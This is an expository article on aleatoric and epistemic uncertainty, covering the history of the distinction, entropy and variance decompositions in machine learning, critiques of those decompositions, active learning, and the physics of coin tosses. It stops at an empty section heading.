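# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and which kinds greater intelligence can reduce

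## What aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process being predicted, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's ignorance. Many people also use the division to decide how to deal with uncertainty, because they believe more knowledge will shrink epistemic uncertainty but leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

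Consider four questions. Someone who has looked nothing up should give each of them a probability of one half today:

- Someone is about to toss a fair coin. Will it land heads?
- Someone has tossed a fair coin and is covering it with a hand. Is it heads?
- Is the trillionth decimal digit of pi even?
- Will a particular radioactive atom decay within its half-life?

These uncertainties differ in what it would take to remove them. Lifting the hand shows how the covered coin landed. The digit of pi can be computed from the definition of pi, without any observation. Until someone does the calculation, there is no reason to favour even or odd, because five of the ten digits are even. The coin that has not yet been tossed is harder to predict, but a precise enough measurement of its speed and spin as it leaves the thumb would in principle show how it will land. For the atom, we can apparently only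 wait. Its half-life is by definition the time within which it has an even chance of decaying, and physicists know of no earlier measurement that would improve on those odds.

### The two definitions

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Engineers often write "aleatory" instead of "aleatoric". In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and epistemic uncertainty with the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word.

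By this usage, uncertainty about the atom and the coming toss is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the covered coin is epistemic, because the coin has already landed and only the guesser does not know the result. The digit of pi does not fit either category well. It is not random, so uncertainty about it cannot be aleatoric. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that additional information can reduce, and a person who knows what pi is already has all the information needed to determine the digit.

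The difficulty remains under a formal definition. A predictor receives inputs *x* and tries to predict an outcome *Y*. Even if it knew the true relation between the two, several outcomes would often be possible, with probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of *Y* given *x*, and epistemic uncertainty as everything that remains. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore always relative to a stated set of inputs, and a different set can give a different amount. The digit of pi has zero variance whatever the inputs, so all the doubt about it is epistemic, as with the Swahili word.

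Computational uncertainty, also called logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has, and enough calculation would remove it. The aleatoric-epistemic division has no separate category for it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers need to distinguish many concepts, but the aleatoric-epistemic view covers only two.

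### From games of chance to machine learning

The division is about as old as the mathematics of probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced it in *The Emergence of Probability*, first published in 1975. His chapter *Duality* (2006 edition) puts the birth of probability in the decade around 1660. It also corrects details of the legend that the subject began in 1654, when Blaise Pascal solved two problems about games and wrote to Pierre de Fermat. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook in 1657. In 1662 the Port Royal *Logic* gave the first numerical measurements of something called "probability", and the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical conclusions from records of deaths.

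The word "probability" had two meanings from the start. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, a review of Hacking's book, describes them as a degree of belief and a statistical frequency, and adds that the modern axioms of probability, which A. N. Kolmogorov set out in 1933, are consistent with either. Other historians accept the double meaning but have disputed Hacking's dating. Hacking placed the idea of evidence around 1660, but Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found it in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their point.

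Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* retells an example from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the two meanings of probability give different values. Suppose a coin is biased, but you do not know in which direction. Your degree of belief in heads is one half, because you have no reason to prefer either side, but the frequency of heads is an unknown number other than one half.

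Laplace thought that chance was ultimately a name for ignorance. His *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant. "For it, nothing would be uncertain", and the past and future would be equally plain. Laplace required this intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, to have both the data and a mind vast enough to analyze them. A being that knew the complete state of the world but had only a modest ability to calculate would still be unsure about most of what comes next. Later writers usually remember the demon for its knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, present it as the one exception to their statement that no additional information helps with a coin flip.

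The two words entered engineering through the analysis of rare and serious accidents. In the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a store for nuclear waste in New Mexico, analysts distinguished uncertainty about which disruptions might occur at the site over 10,000 years from uncertainty about the correct values for many of the model's inputs. Helton, Martell and Tierney (2000), in *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, call the first kind stochastic or aleatory and the second subjective or epistemic.

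In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard to nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached significantly different results for most sites, and nobody could fully explain why. In response, the government and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its 1997 report adopted "aleatory" and "epistemic" because each has a single interpretation, whereas analysts were using "uncertainty" in several senses. The committee explained the difference by imagining thousands of years of earthquake records for one site. Epistemic uncertainty would fall to nearly zero, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance. The committee conceded that the division is "somewhat arbitrary", since better models might partly reduce what it had classed as random.

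A panel that reviewed the committee's work was more doubtful. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the panel points out that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin that has yet to be flipped, where the uncertainty is aleatory, as on one that has been flipped but not revealed, where the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic. That is right for someone who has to bet immediately. But if the gambler can pay to look at the coin before betting, the distinction matters a good deal, because looking reveals the result only if the coin has already been flipped.

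Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define the distinction in practical terms. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler does not.

The two kinds often sit inside one calculation. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, take a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Resistance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve. The probability of failure is then

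Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a point. If the engineer knows all four numbers exactly, this 0.27 percent is purely aleatory. In practice the engineer has estimated them from limited tests, and the answer is sensitive to the estimates. With a standard deviation of 12 for resistance in place of 10, the same formula gives about 0.9 percent. Doubt over which figure is right is epistemic, and more tests would reduce it.

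Machine-learning researchers began using the terms in about 2014, and the meaning gradually narrowed. Gruber and colleagues report that engineers had originally counted many things as relevant knowledge, including expert judgement, additional variables and the correct form of the model. With the rise of deep neural networks, researchers began to assume that the model was flexible enough to capture the truth. Epistemic uncertainty then came to mean doubt about the model's parameters, which more training data would remove. Neither meaning covers uncertainty that could be reduced by working out what existing knowledge implies.

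### Bits, information sets and calibration

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. An outcome with probability *p* carries a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits if it happens, and entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes:

*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*).

A 50/50 event has an entropy of 1 bit. In a 90/10 event, the likely outcome has a surprise of 0.15 bits and the unlikely one 3.32 bits. The entropy is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.47 bits. A 99/1 event has an entropy of 0.08 bits. For someone who hasn't calculated it, the trillionth digit of pi has ten equally likely values, so its entropy is 3.32 bits. Learning that the digit is even would remove 1 bit and leave 2.32.

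Entropy measures the amount of uncertainty but does not distinguish between its kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. But a few dozen practice tosses would teach a predictor a lot about the second coin and nothing about the first.

The amount of uncertainty also depends on the predictor's information set, which is everything the predictor can use: the inputs for the case at hand, any training data, and background knowledge. If one person peeks at the covered coin and another does not, its entropy is 0 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. Adding information never raises entropy on average, although a single new fact can turn a confident prediction into a 50/50 one.

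Pi is also a problem for the standard entropy formula. The definition of pi fixes every digit, so the formula gives an entropy of zero for anyone whose information includes that definition. Yet a person who has not calculated the digit is still right to assign a probability of one half. The formula assumes that the predictor has already drawn every conclusion the information allows, which no real predictor has done.

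Calibration is a test of whether stated probabilities can be trusted. A predictor is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Daston lists four meanings people have given to a "70 percent chance of rain", including the forecaster's degree of certainty and the share of well-informed meteorologists who expect rain. We can check calibration without choosing among these meanings, by counting how often it rains on days given a 70 percent chance.

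A calibrated predictor can still be wrong often. Someone who gives every fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads has perfect calibration and, when pressed for a definite answer, will be wrong half the time. Or take a town where it rains on 30 percent of days:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of rain | 30% every day | 90% on a quarter of days, 10% on the rest |
| Rain on those days | 30% | 90% and 10% |
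| Wrong when pressed for yes or no | 30% of days | 10% of days |
| Average entropy of the forecast | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but B is far more useful. The figures do not show where B's advantage comes from. B may have better instruments or make better use of the same readings as A.

### Three ways to shrink uncertainty

Most writing on the subject treats gathering data as the way to reduce uncertainty, but the data has to be of the right kind. If a coin has been tossed and covered by a hand, a million further tosses of the same coin would reveal nothing about which face is up, while one look under the hand would settle it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces one bit of uncertainty at all, but a single observation obtained by a different route removes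 the whole bit.

Calculating from data already held can reduce uncertainty about the physical world, as it can about a digit of pi. Laplace's example is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit and, "after immense calculations", put its closest approach to the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Clairaut was right that it would come later than Halley had estimated, though it came in the middle of March, a few weeks before his own date. Nobody had seen the comet for more than seventy years when Clairaut began, so he improved the prediction without any new sightings.

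Acting on the world can make the outcome itself less uncertain. A person who wants to be sure of heads can set the coin down heads up. In the example from Li and colleagues, a builder who raises a structure's average resistance from 50 to 60 cuts its chance of failure from 27 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The builder has learned nothing about the old design, but is now making predictions about a different, safer structure.

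Greater intelligence could help with all three, since it takes skill to choose an informative measurement or design a stronger beam. But making the measurement and building the beam also take time and access to the world, whereas calculation needs only existing information and the capacity to process it. If an AI far more intelligent than any person had exactly the information people have today, and could not observe or change anything further, which of our uncertainties could it remove?

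## How machine learning splits the uncertainty of a prediction

A machine-learning system that sorts images or forecasts the weather usually gives its prediction as a set of probabilities. These show how uncertain the prediction is overall, but not how much of that uncertainty more training data would remove. To find out, researchers compare the predictions of several models. If every model puts the chance of rain at 50 percent, rain is probably hard to predict from the available readings. If half the models put it near 100 percent and the other half near zero, some of them must be wrong, and more data should show which.

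### The entropy formula

The most common way to put numbers on this idea uses entropy. Suppose several models have each assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes, and we trust the models equally. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each model's own prediction, and average those entropies. This is the aleatoric part.
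3. Subtract the second number from the first. The remainder is the epistemic part, and it measures how much the models disagree.

In symbols, where *Y* is the outcome and *θ* is the model that happens to be right,

*H*(*Y*) = E[*H*(*Y* | *θ*)] + *I*(*Y*; *θ*).

E stands for an average over the models. The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is the average drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning which model is right. Any uncertainty in the right model's prediction would remain, so the second step counts as aleatoric. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the mathematics to a 1965 text and its formal use for this purpose to a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues.

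Here is the calculation for two equally trusted models and a yes-or-no outcome:

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric: average entropy | Epistemic: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

In the first three rows the averaged prediction is 0.5, so the total is 1 bit and only the split differs. The third row also shows why disagreement is a kind of information. Before the outcome is known, the two models are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the models. If the answer is "yes", the odds become nine to one in favour of the first model, and 0.47 bits of that uncertainty remain. The outcome therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about which model to trust, which matches the number in the table.

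The last row shows that the aleatoric column can be wrong. The outcome has no randomness if the first model is right and 1 bit if the second is right. The formula gives 0.5 bits, which is wrong in either case. *JUCAL* (2026) describes this kind of situation as epistemic uncertainty about whether the aleatoric uncertainty is large or small.

### The same split with variance

For numerical outcomes such as temperatures, researchers often use variance instead. The law of total variance gives a split of the same form:

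Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *θ*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *θ*]).

The first term on the right is the average of the variances that the models predict. The second is the variance between their central forecasts. If one model forecasts 18 degrees for tomorrow and another 22, each with a standard deviation of 3, the average variance is 9. Each forecast is 2 degrees from their mean, so the variance between them is 4, and the total is 13. By this measure, about 30 percent of the uncertainty is epistemic.

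The two versions can give different proportions. If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the models that gave 0.9 and 0.1 have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16, or 64 percent, is epistemic. With entropy, the epistemic share is 53 percent.

Variance can also miss a disagreement between models. Suppose one model predicts a temperature very close to either 17 or 23 degrees, with equal chances, while another predicts a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 3. Both predictions have a mean of 20 and a variance of about 9, so the variance formula gives almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though a single reading would very probably show which model was right. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends adding the entropy version because mutual information depends on the whole shape of each prediction.

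### Three parts of a predictor's error

Another common split concerns the errors a predictor makes on new cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare three predictors: the best possible one for the given inputs (*f\**), the best one in the model class (*h\**), and the one the learner actually chose from its limited data (*ĥ*). If *R* is a predictor's average error on new cases, then

*R*(*ĥ*) = *R*(*f\**) + [*R*(*h\**) − *R*(*f\**)] + [*R*(*ĥ*) − *R*(*h\**)].

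The three terms are the irreducible error, the approximation error and the estimation error. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman's own names are a trap here, because they call the uncertainty behind the third term "approximation uncertainty".)

Suppose *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and *y* is *x*² plus random noise with a variance of 0.09. A learner that considers only straight lines cannot follow the curve. The best line available is flat, at a height of one third. From a small sample, the learner might choose the line 0.4 + 0.1*x* instead. Its average squared error then breaks down as follows:

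| Part | Cause | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | Noise in *y* | 0.090 |
| Approximation error | The best line is not the true curve | 0.089 |
| Estimation error | The learner chose a slightly wrong line | 0.008 |
| Total | | 0.187 |

More data would eventually remove the 0.008. Allowing curves would remove the 0.089, but the learner would then need more data to choose a curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify both errors as epistemic, while some researchers count approximation error as aleatoric.

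The entropy and variance formulas count only the smallest of these three parts as epistemic, because they compare models from the same class. With unlimited data, every straight-line model would converge to the same flat line and the disagreement would be zero, but the line would still be off by a third at *x* = 0. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think ignoring this kind of error is partly unavoidable, since a learner has to assume something. They also argue that the error mostly disappears for very flexible methods such as deep neural networks. Those methods can still have large estimation error where data are sparse.

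### How ensembles supply the models

A single neural network outputs probabilities but no measure of how much to trust them. In principle, Bayesian statistics provides this measure by assigning a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, given the data. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a small sample of plausible networks.

The best-known method is the deep ensemble, which trains the same network several times from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where training examples are plentiful and often differ where examples are scarce. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation, since it runs a single network many times on the same input and switches off a different random set of units each time. A third method, the Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve around the weights of one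 trained network and draws further networks from the curve.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because training takes a lot of compute. They warn that such a small sample will miss some plausible models, and that this harms the estimate of epistemic uncertainty most.

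The number of models also limits how large the epistemic estimate can be. The formula measures disagreement as information about which model is right, and for five equally trusted models this cannot exceed log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Total uncertainty can reach almost 10 bits in a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories. If five networks are given a completely unfamiliar image and their averaged prediction has an entropy of 9 bits, the formula assigns at least 6.7 of those bits to aleatoric uncertainty, whatever the cause. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examines how the possible scores depend on the number of models and categories, and connects these limits to "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which the epistemic estimate falls although the training data are still inadequate.

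### Two scores that rise and fall together

If the formula separated two kinds of uncertainty, some images should score high on one and low on the other. For example, a blurred photograph of a common animal would have high aleatoric uncertainty, and a sharp photograph of something not in the training data would have high epistemic uncertainty.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods for producing a range of predictions, including deep ensembles and dropout, and compared how the two scores ranked the images. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories, eleven of the twelve methods reached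 at least 0.93. (Later reviews, including Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, quote the range as 0.8 to 0.999.)

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is expected. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has trained on fewer of them and should have higher uncertainty of both kinds. To estimate how much of the correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic scores with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

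They also found two nearly independent scores. One is the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction, and the other measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Their correlation was only 0.15, so the fault lies mainly with the formula, not the photographs. But the researchers had tuned the distance score to detect images with a particular level of distortion, and its advantage over other methods vanished at the next level up.

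The two scores move together because unfamiliar images tend to raise both. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, points out that networks often give flatter probabilities for such images. Flat probabilities have high entropy, so ignorance raises the models' average entropy, which the formula counts as aleatoric uncertainty. As a result, the aleatoric score picks out unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic score, which is the one meant to detect them.

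Mucsányi and colleagues studied only image classifiers that had finished training on plenty of data. Other researchers have varied the conditions and found the same problem to different degrees. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several methods on numerical predictions and photographs of faces, and ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), ensembles again did best when the researchers trained every member from scratch. Their epistemic scores on ImageNet passed the tests for independence, but their aleatoric scores did not.

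### Ignorance and disagreement

Wimmer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to an unlimited number of models. Suppose a learner has never seen a certain coin tossed and considers every possible bias equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The formula classifies 0.28 bits of the learner's uncertainty as epistemic and 0.72 bits as aleatoric, although one might expect all of it to be epistemic.

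Now suppose the learner finds out that the coin has either two heads or two tails. It knows more than before, because it has ruled out every bias in between. Yet its epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is now 1 bit, the highest possible value. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance.

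Defenders of the formula reply that the second learner does have the most to gain, because after one toss it would know how every later toss will land. The first learner would gain very little from one toss. After a head, it should put the chance of another head at two thirds, which still has an entropy of 0.92 bits.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe two positions on a coin that is known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, and consider them equally well founded. One is that epistemic uncertainty is maximal, and the other is that there is almost none, because only two hypotheses are left. But Wimmer and colleagues' requirements do not support "almost none". One requirement is that spreading belief further out around the same average should never lower epistemic uncertainty. Moving all the belief from the full range of biases to its two ends spreads it in this way, so by that rule the second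 learner must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the first.

The two sides are measuring different things. Mutual information measures how much learning the right hypothesis would reveal about the next toss. It is well defined and has practical uses, but it doesn't measure how little the learner knows, and a single number cannot be expected to measure both.

Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues show that the difference matters outside coin examples. They trained several kinds of learner on between 1 and 100 percent of the available data. More data should not change aleatoric uncertainty, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew. In another experiment, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. A Laplace approximation raised almost only its epistemic score, which is the right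 response to an unfamiliar shape, while an ensemble raised both its epistemic and aleatoric scores. Across the experiments, the estimates of total uncertainty were fairly sensible, and most of the problems came from how the formula divided the total.

Other measures avoid some of these problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a version of the variance split that treats each category separately. It also cites evidence that existing epistemic estimators do little better than chance when the outcomes are ambiguous, so a better formula may not be enough.

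### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, instead defines uncertainty in terms of the decision that a prediction informs. Someone has to choose an action without knowing the outcome, and a loss function specifies how bad each action would be for each outcome. The person picks the action with the lowest expected loss under their current beliefs. Their uncertainty is the expected loss of that action.

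Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance, getting caught in the rain without one causes 5, and the other two combinations cause none. If the chance of rain is 50 percent, carrying the umbrella is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the chance is one in six, carrying it and leaving it at home both have an expected loss of 0.83. Measured by expected loss, your uncertainty is therefore greater at one in six than at 50 percent, although the entropy is lower (0.65 bits against 1 bit).

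Variance and entropy are both special cases of the expected loss of the best action. If the task is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is to name the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best action is to state the probabilities one believes, and the expected loss is the entropy. The choice between variance and entropy therefore follows from the decision being made.

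Reducible uncertainty is the part that the learner would lose, on average, with unlimited further data:

reducible uncertainty = *h*(now) − E[*h*(after unlimited further data)].

Here *h* is the expected loss of the best action, and the average is over the data the real world might supply. The irreducible part is what would remain after seeing that data. The definition works for any learning method, including non-Bayesian ones, but it requires stating where the new data will come from. A different source can give a different answer, as with the covered coin, which no number of further tosses would reveal. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* similarly divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the usual source would remove and a part that needs a different source.

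Because nobody has unlimited data, the standard formula can only forecast how much entropy would remain with it. The average entropy of the current models is the learner's best guess at that amount, and the disagreement term is a guess at how much would go away. Both guesses depend on the learner's beliefs, which may be far from the truth while data are scarce.

A fair coin shows how far off the guess can be. A learner that initially considers every bias equally likely sees one toss land heads. It now puts the chance of heads at two thirds, so its total uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The formula divides this into 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.20 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that more tosses will remove 0.20 bits. But because the coin is fair, more tosses will bring the learner's estimate back to one half and raise its total uncertainty by 0.08 bits, to 1 bit.

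Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this kind of error for a fair coin and for numbers drawn from a bell curve. They gave the learner 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and repeated the exercise 50 times. They chose problems in which the learner could update its beliefs exactly and was certain to find the truth eventually, so that any error would come from having too little data. The estimates could be badly wrong at first but improved with more data. They note that in two earlier studies, one by some of the same researchers and one by Wimmer and colleagues, assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear might have been more accurate than using the formula.

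This also helps to explain the results on ImageNet. If a learner guesses both scores from the same incomplete knowledge, it is not surprising that each partly measures what the other is meant to measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four different quantities, including the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the entropy a model would have after unlimited data. They stress that a model's own uncertainty is no substitute for checking its predictions against reality.

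### BALD and the choice of training data

The disagreement term is also used in active learning, where a system has many unlabelled examples and people can label only a few of them. There the term is called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and the system uses it to pick the examples on which the models disagree most.

Picking the examples with the highest total entropy, instead of the highest BALD scores, may select ones whose labels would not help to choose between the models. If every model gives a blurred image a 50 percent chance of being a cat, its total entropy is 1 bit but its BALD score is zero. An image for which the models give chances of 90 and 10 percent has the same total entropy but a BALD score of 0.53 bits, so its label would help to choose between them.

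The experiments confirm that BALD selects better training data than total entropy does. This puzzled Bickford Smith and colleagues, because in the same experiments BALD tended to be the worse of the two at estimating how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. Their explanation is that BALD also estimates how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, and it was more accurate at this in the coin and bell-curve tests. A system that labels a few examples at a time mainly needs an estimate of the next one's value.

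They do not claim this holds everywhere. BALD also rewards learning about parameters even when they don't matter for the predictions of interest, and methods that target those predictions directly can do better.

### Why people still use the split

According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the formula remains standard for at least three tasks: choosing training data, deciding when a system should decline to answer, and spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Despite their criticism, Wimmer and colleagues list cases in which the epistemic score was informative. In one study of autonomous driving, it helped predict accidents. In another study, researchers used it to filter out unreliable marks in a test of spoken language.

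The practical argument for the split is that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Suppose a hospital's system gives no clear answer on whether an X-ray shows a fracture. If its models disagree because they were trained on few X-rays of that bone, the developers should collect more. If they all put the probability of a fracture at 50 percent, a different scan of the patient is more likely to help. A score that points to the right response more often than chance would be useful, even if it doesn't fully separate the two kinds.

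That argument is sound, but it has to be tested for each use. Mucsányi and colleagues found that no single score was best at everything, and that the best methods differed even between detecting errors and avoiding them. Total uncertainty works well for telling right answers from wrong ones, so that task needs no split. An ICLR blog post suggests keeping the two words as rough labels, as long as researchers specify what they are measuring and for which task. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the numerical scores have been useful for structured tasks such as classification, but have doubts about using them for chatbots, which can change what they know during a task by asking a question.

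### More data, but the same learner

All these definitions depend on what would happen if the data changed. Bickford Smith and colleagues make this explicit by treating the learning method as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, and then imagining giving it more data. This is a sensible way to describe a real system, which may not learn as an ideal reasoner would. But it doesn't account for a learner that works out more from the same data.

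One part of learning theory does take computing time into account. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, adds a fourth term, optimization error, to the split of error. Training a model means searching for the rule that best fits the data, and stopping the search early leaves a rule that fits less well. With few examples and plenty of time, the search can run long enough to make this error negligible. When data are abundant but time is short, a crude search can give better predictions than a careful one because it gets through more examples. Optimization error is now a routine part of the theory, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside approximation and estimation error for systems up to large language models.

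Even so, optimization error only covers the search for the best-fitting rule within a given model class. Once the learner has found that rule, the error is zero, even if the data imply much more. Suppose an ensemble of ordinary neural networks were trained on the first million digits of pi and then used to predict the trillionth. Each network would presumably give every digit a probability of about one tenth. The total uncertainty would be about 3.32 bits and the networks would barely disagree, so the formula would class nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Training on a billion more digits would probably not change this, but someone who recognised the sequence as pi could calculate the trillionth digit without more data.

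## Why the boundary moves and why it still matters

Aleatoric uncertainty is relative to a stated set of inputs, so changing the inputs can turn it into epistemic uncertainty even though nothing in the world has changed. A more detailed model or a wider model class can have the same effect.

### A coin toss with better inputs

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller worked out how an idealised coin lands. His coin has no thickness, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and does not bounce. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, summarise the argument. A coin that leaves the thumb at an upward speed *u* comes back to the same height after 2*u*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it spins at *ω* radians per second, it has by then turned through an angle of

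2*uω*/*g*.

A coin that starts heads up lands heads up if its total rotation in the air is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, and tails up otherwise. On a chart with speed on one axis and spin on the other, heads and tails form alternating stripes. The stripes get thinner as the throw gets more vigorous.

Science News reports that a typical toss lasts about half a second, with the coin's edge moving at 3 metres per second. At that rate, a coin 24 millimetres across, about the size of a US quarter, turns about 20 times. Adding or removing half a turn reverses the result, so a 2.5 percent change in spin is enough to turn heads into tails. People's throws vary by more than that, which is why heads and tails come up about equally often.

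An observer who measures the launch can do better than a bystander. The table shows how much better for Keller's coin at about 20 turns, if the observer's errors in speed and spin are independent and follow a bell curve:

| Typical error in each measurement | Tosses called correctly | Average entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 50% | 1 |
| 1% | 58% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.15 |
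| 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.015 |

Each improvement in the measurements moves some of the uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic, and there is no particular level of precision at which the toss stops being random. A real coin would be harder to predict, because it wobbles, bounces and meets air resistance, but the same physics applies. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) describes a mechanical coin flipper that engineers at Harvard built for the statistician Persi Diaconis. When the machine repeated a launch exactly, the coin landed the same way.

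Human tosses also have a small regularity that anyone can use without instruments. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed that wobble keeps the starting face on top for more than half the flight. From films of real tosses, they estimated that a coin lands with its starting face up about 51 percent of the time.

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people filmed themselves tossing 44 kinds of coin and recorded which side had started on top. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 percent, and showed no bias toward heads or tails. Same-side rates varied considerably between people, from 48.7 to 60.1 percent. The same-side bias also shrank as people made more tosses, perhaps because practice made their tosses less wobbly.

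The uncertainty about a single toss therefore depends on what the guesser knows. Someone who doesn't know which side started on top has 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing the starting side lowers this to 0.9998 bits, and learning that the tosser is the person with the 60.1 percent rate lowers it to 0.97. Even with only the smaller advantage, a gambler who always bet on the starting side would win about $15 on average over 1,000 one-dollar bets at even odds.

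Prediction systems gain from new inputs in the same way. *JUCAL* gives the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, so the model's aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding the location explains much of the difference.

### Earthquake scatter that turned out to repeat

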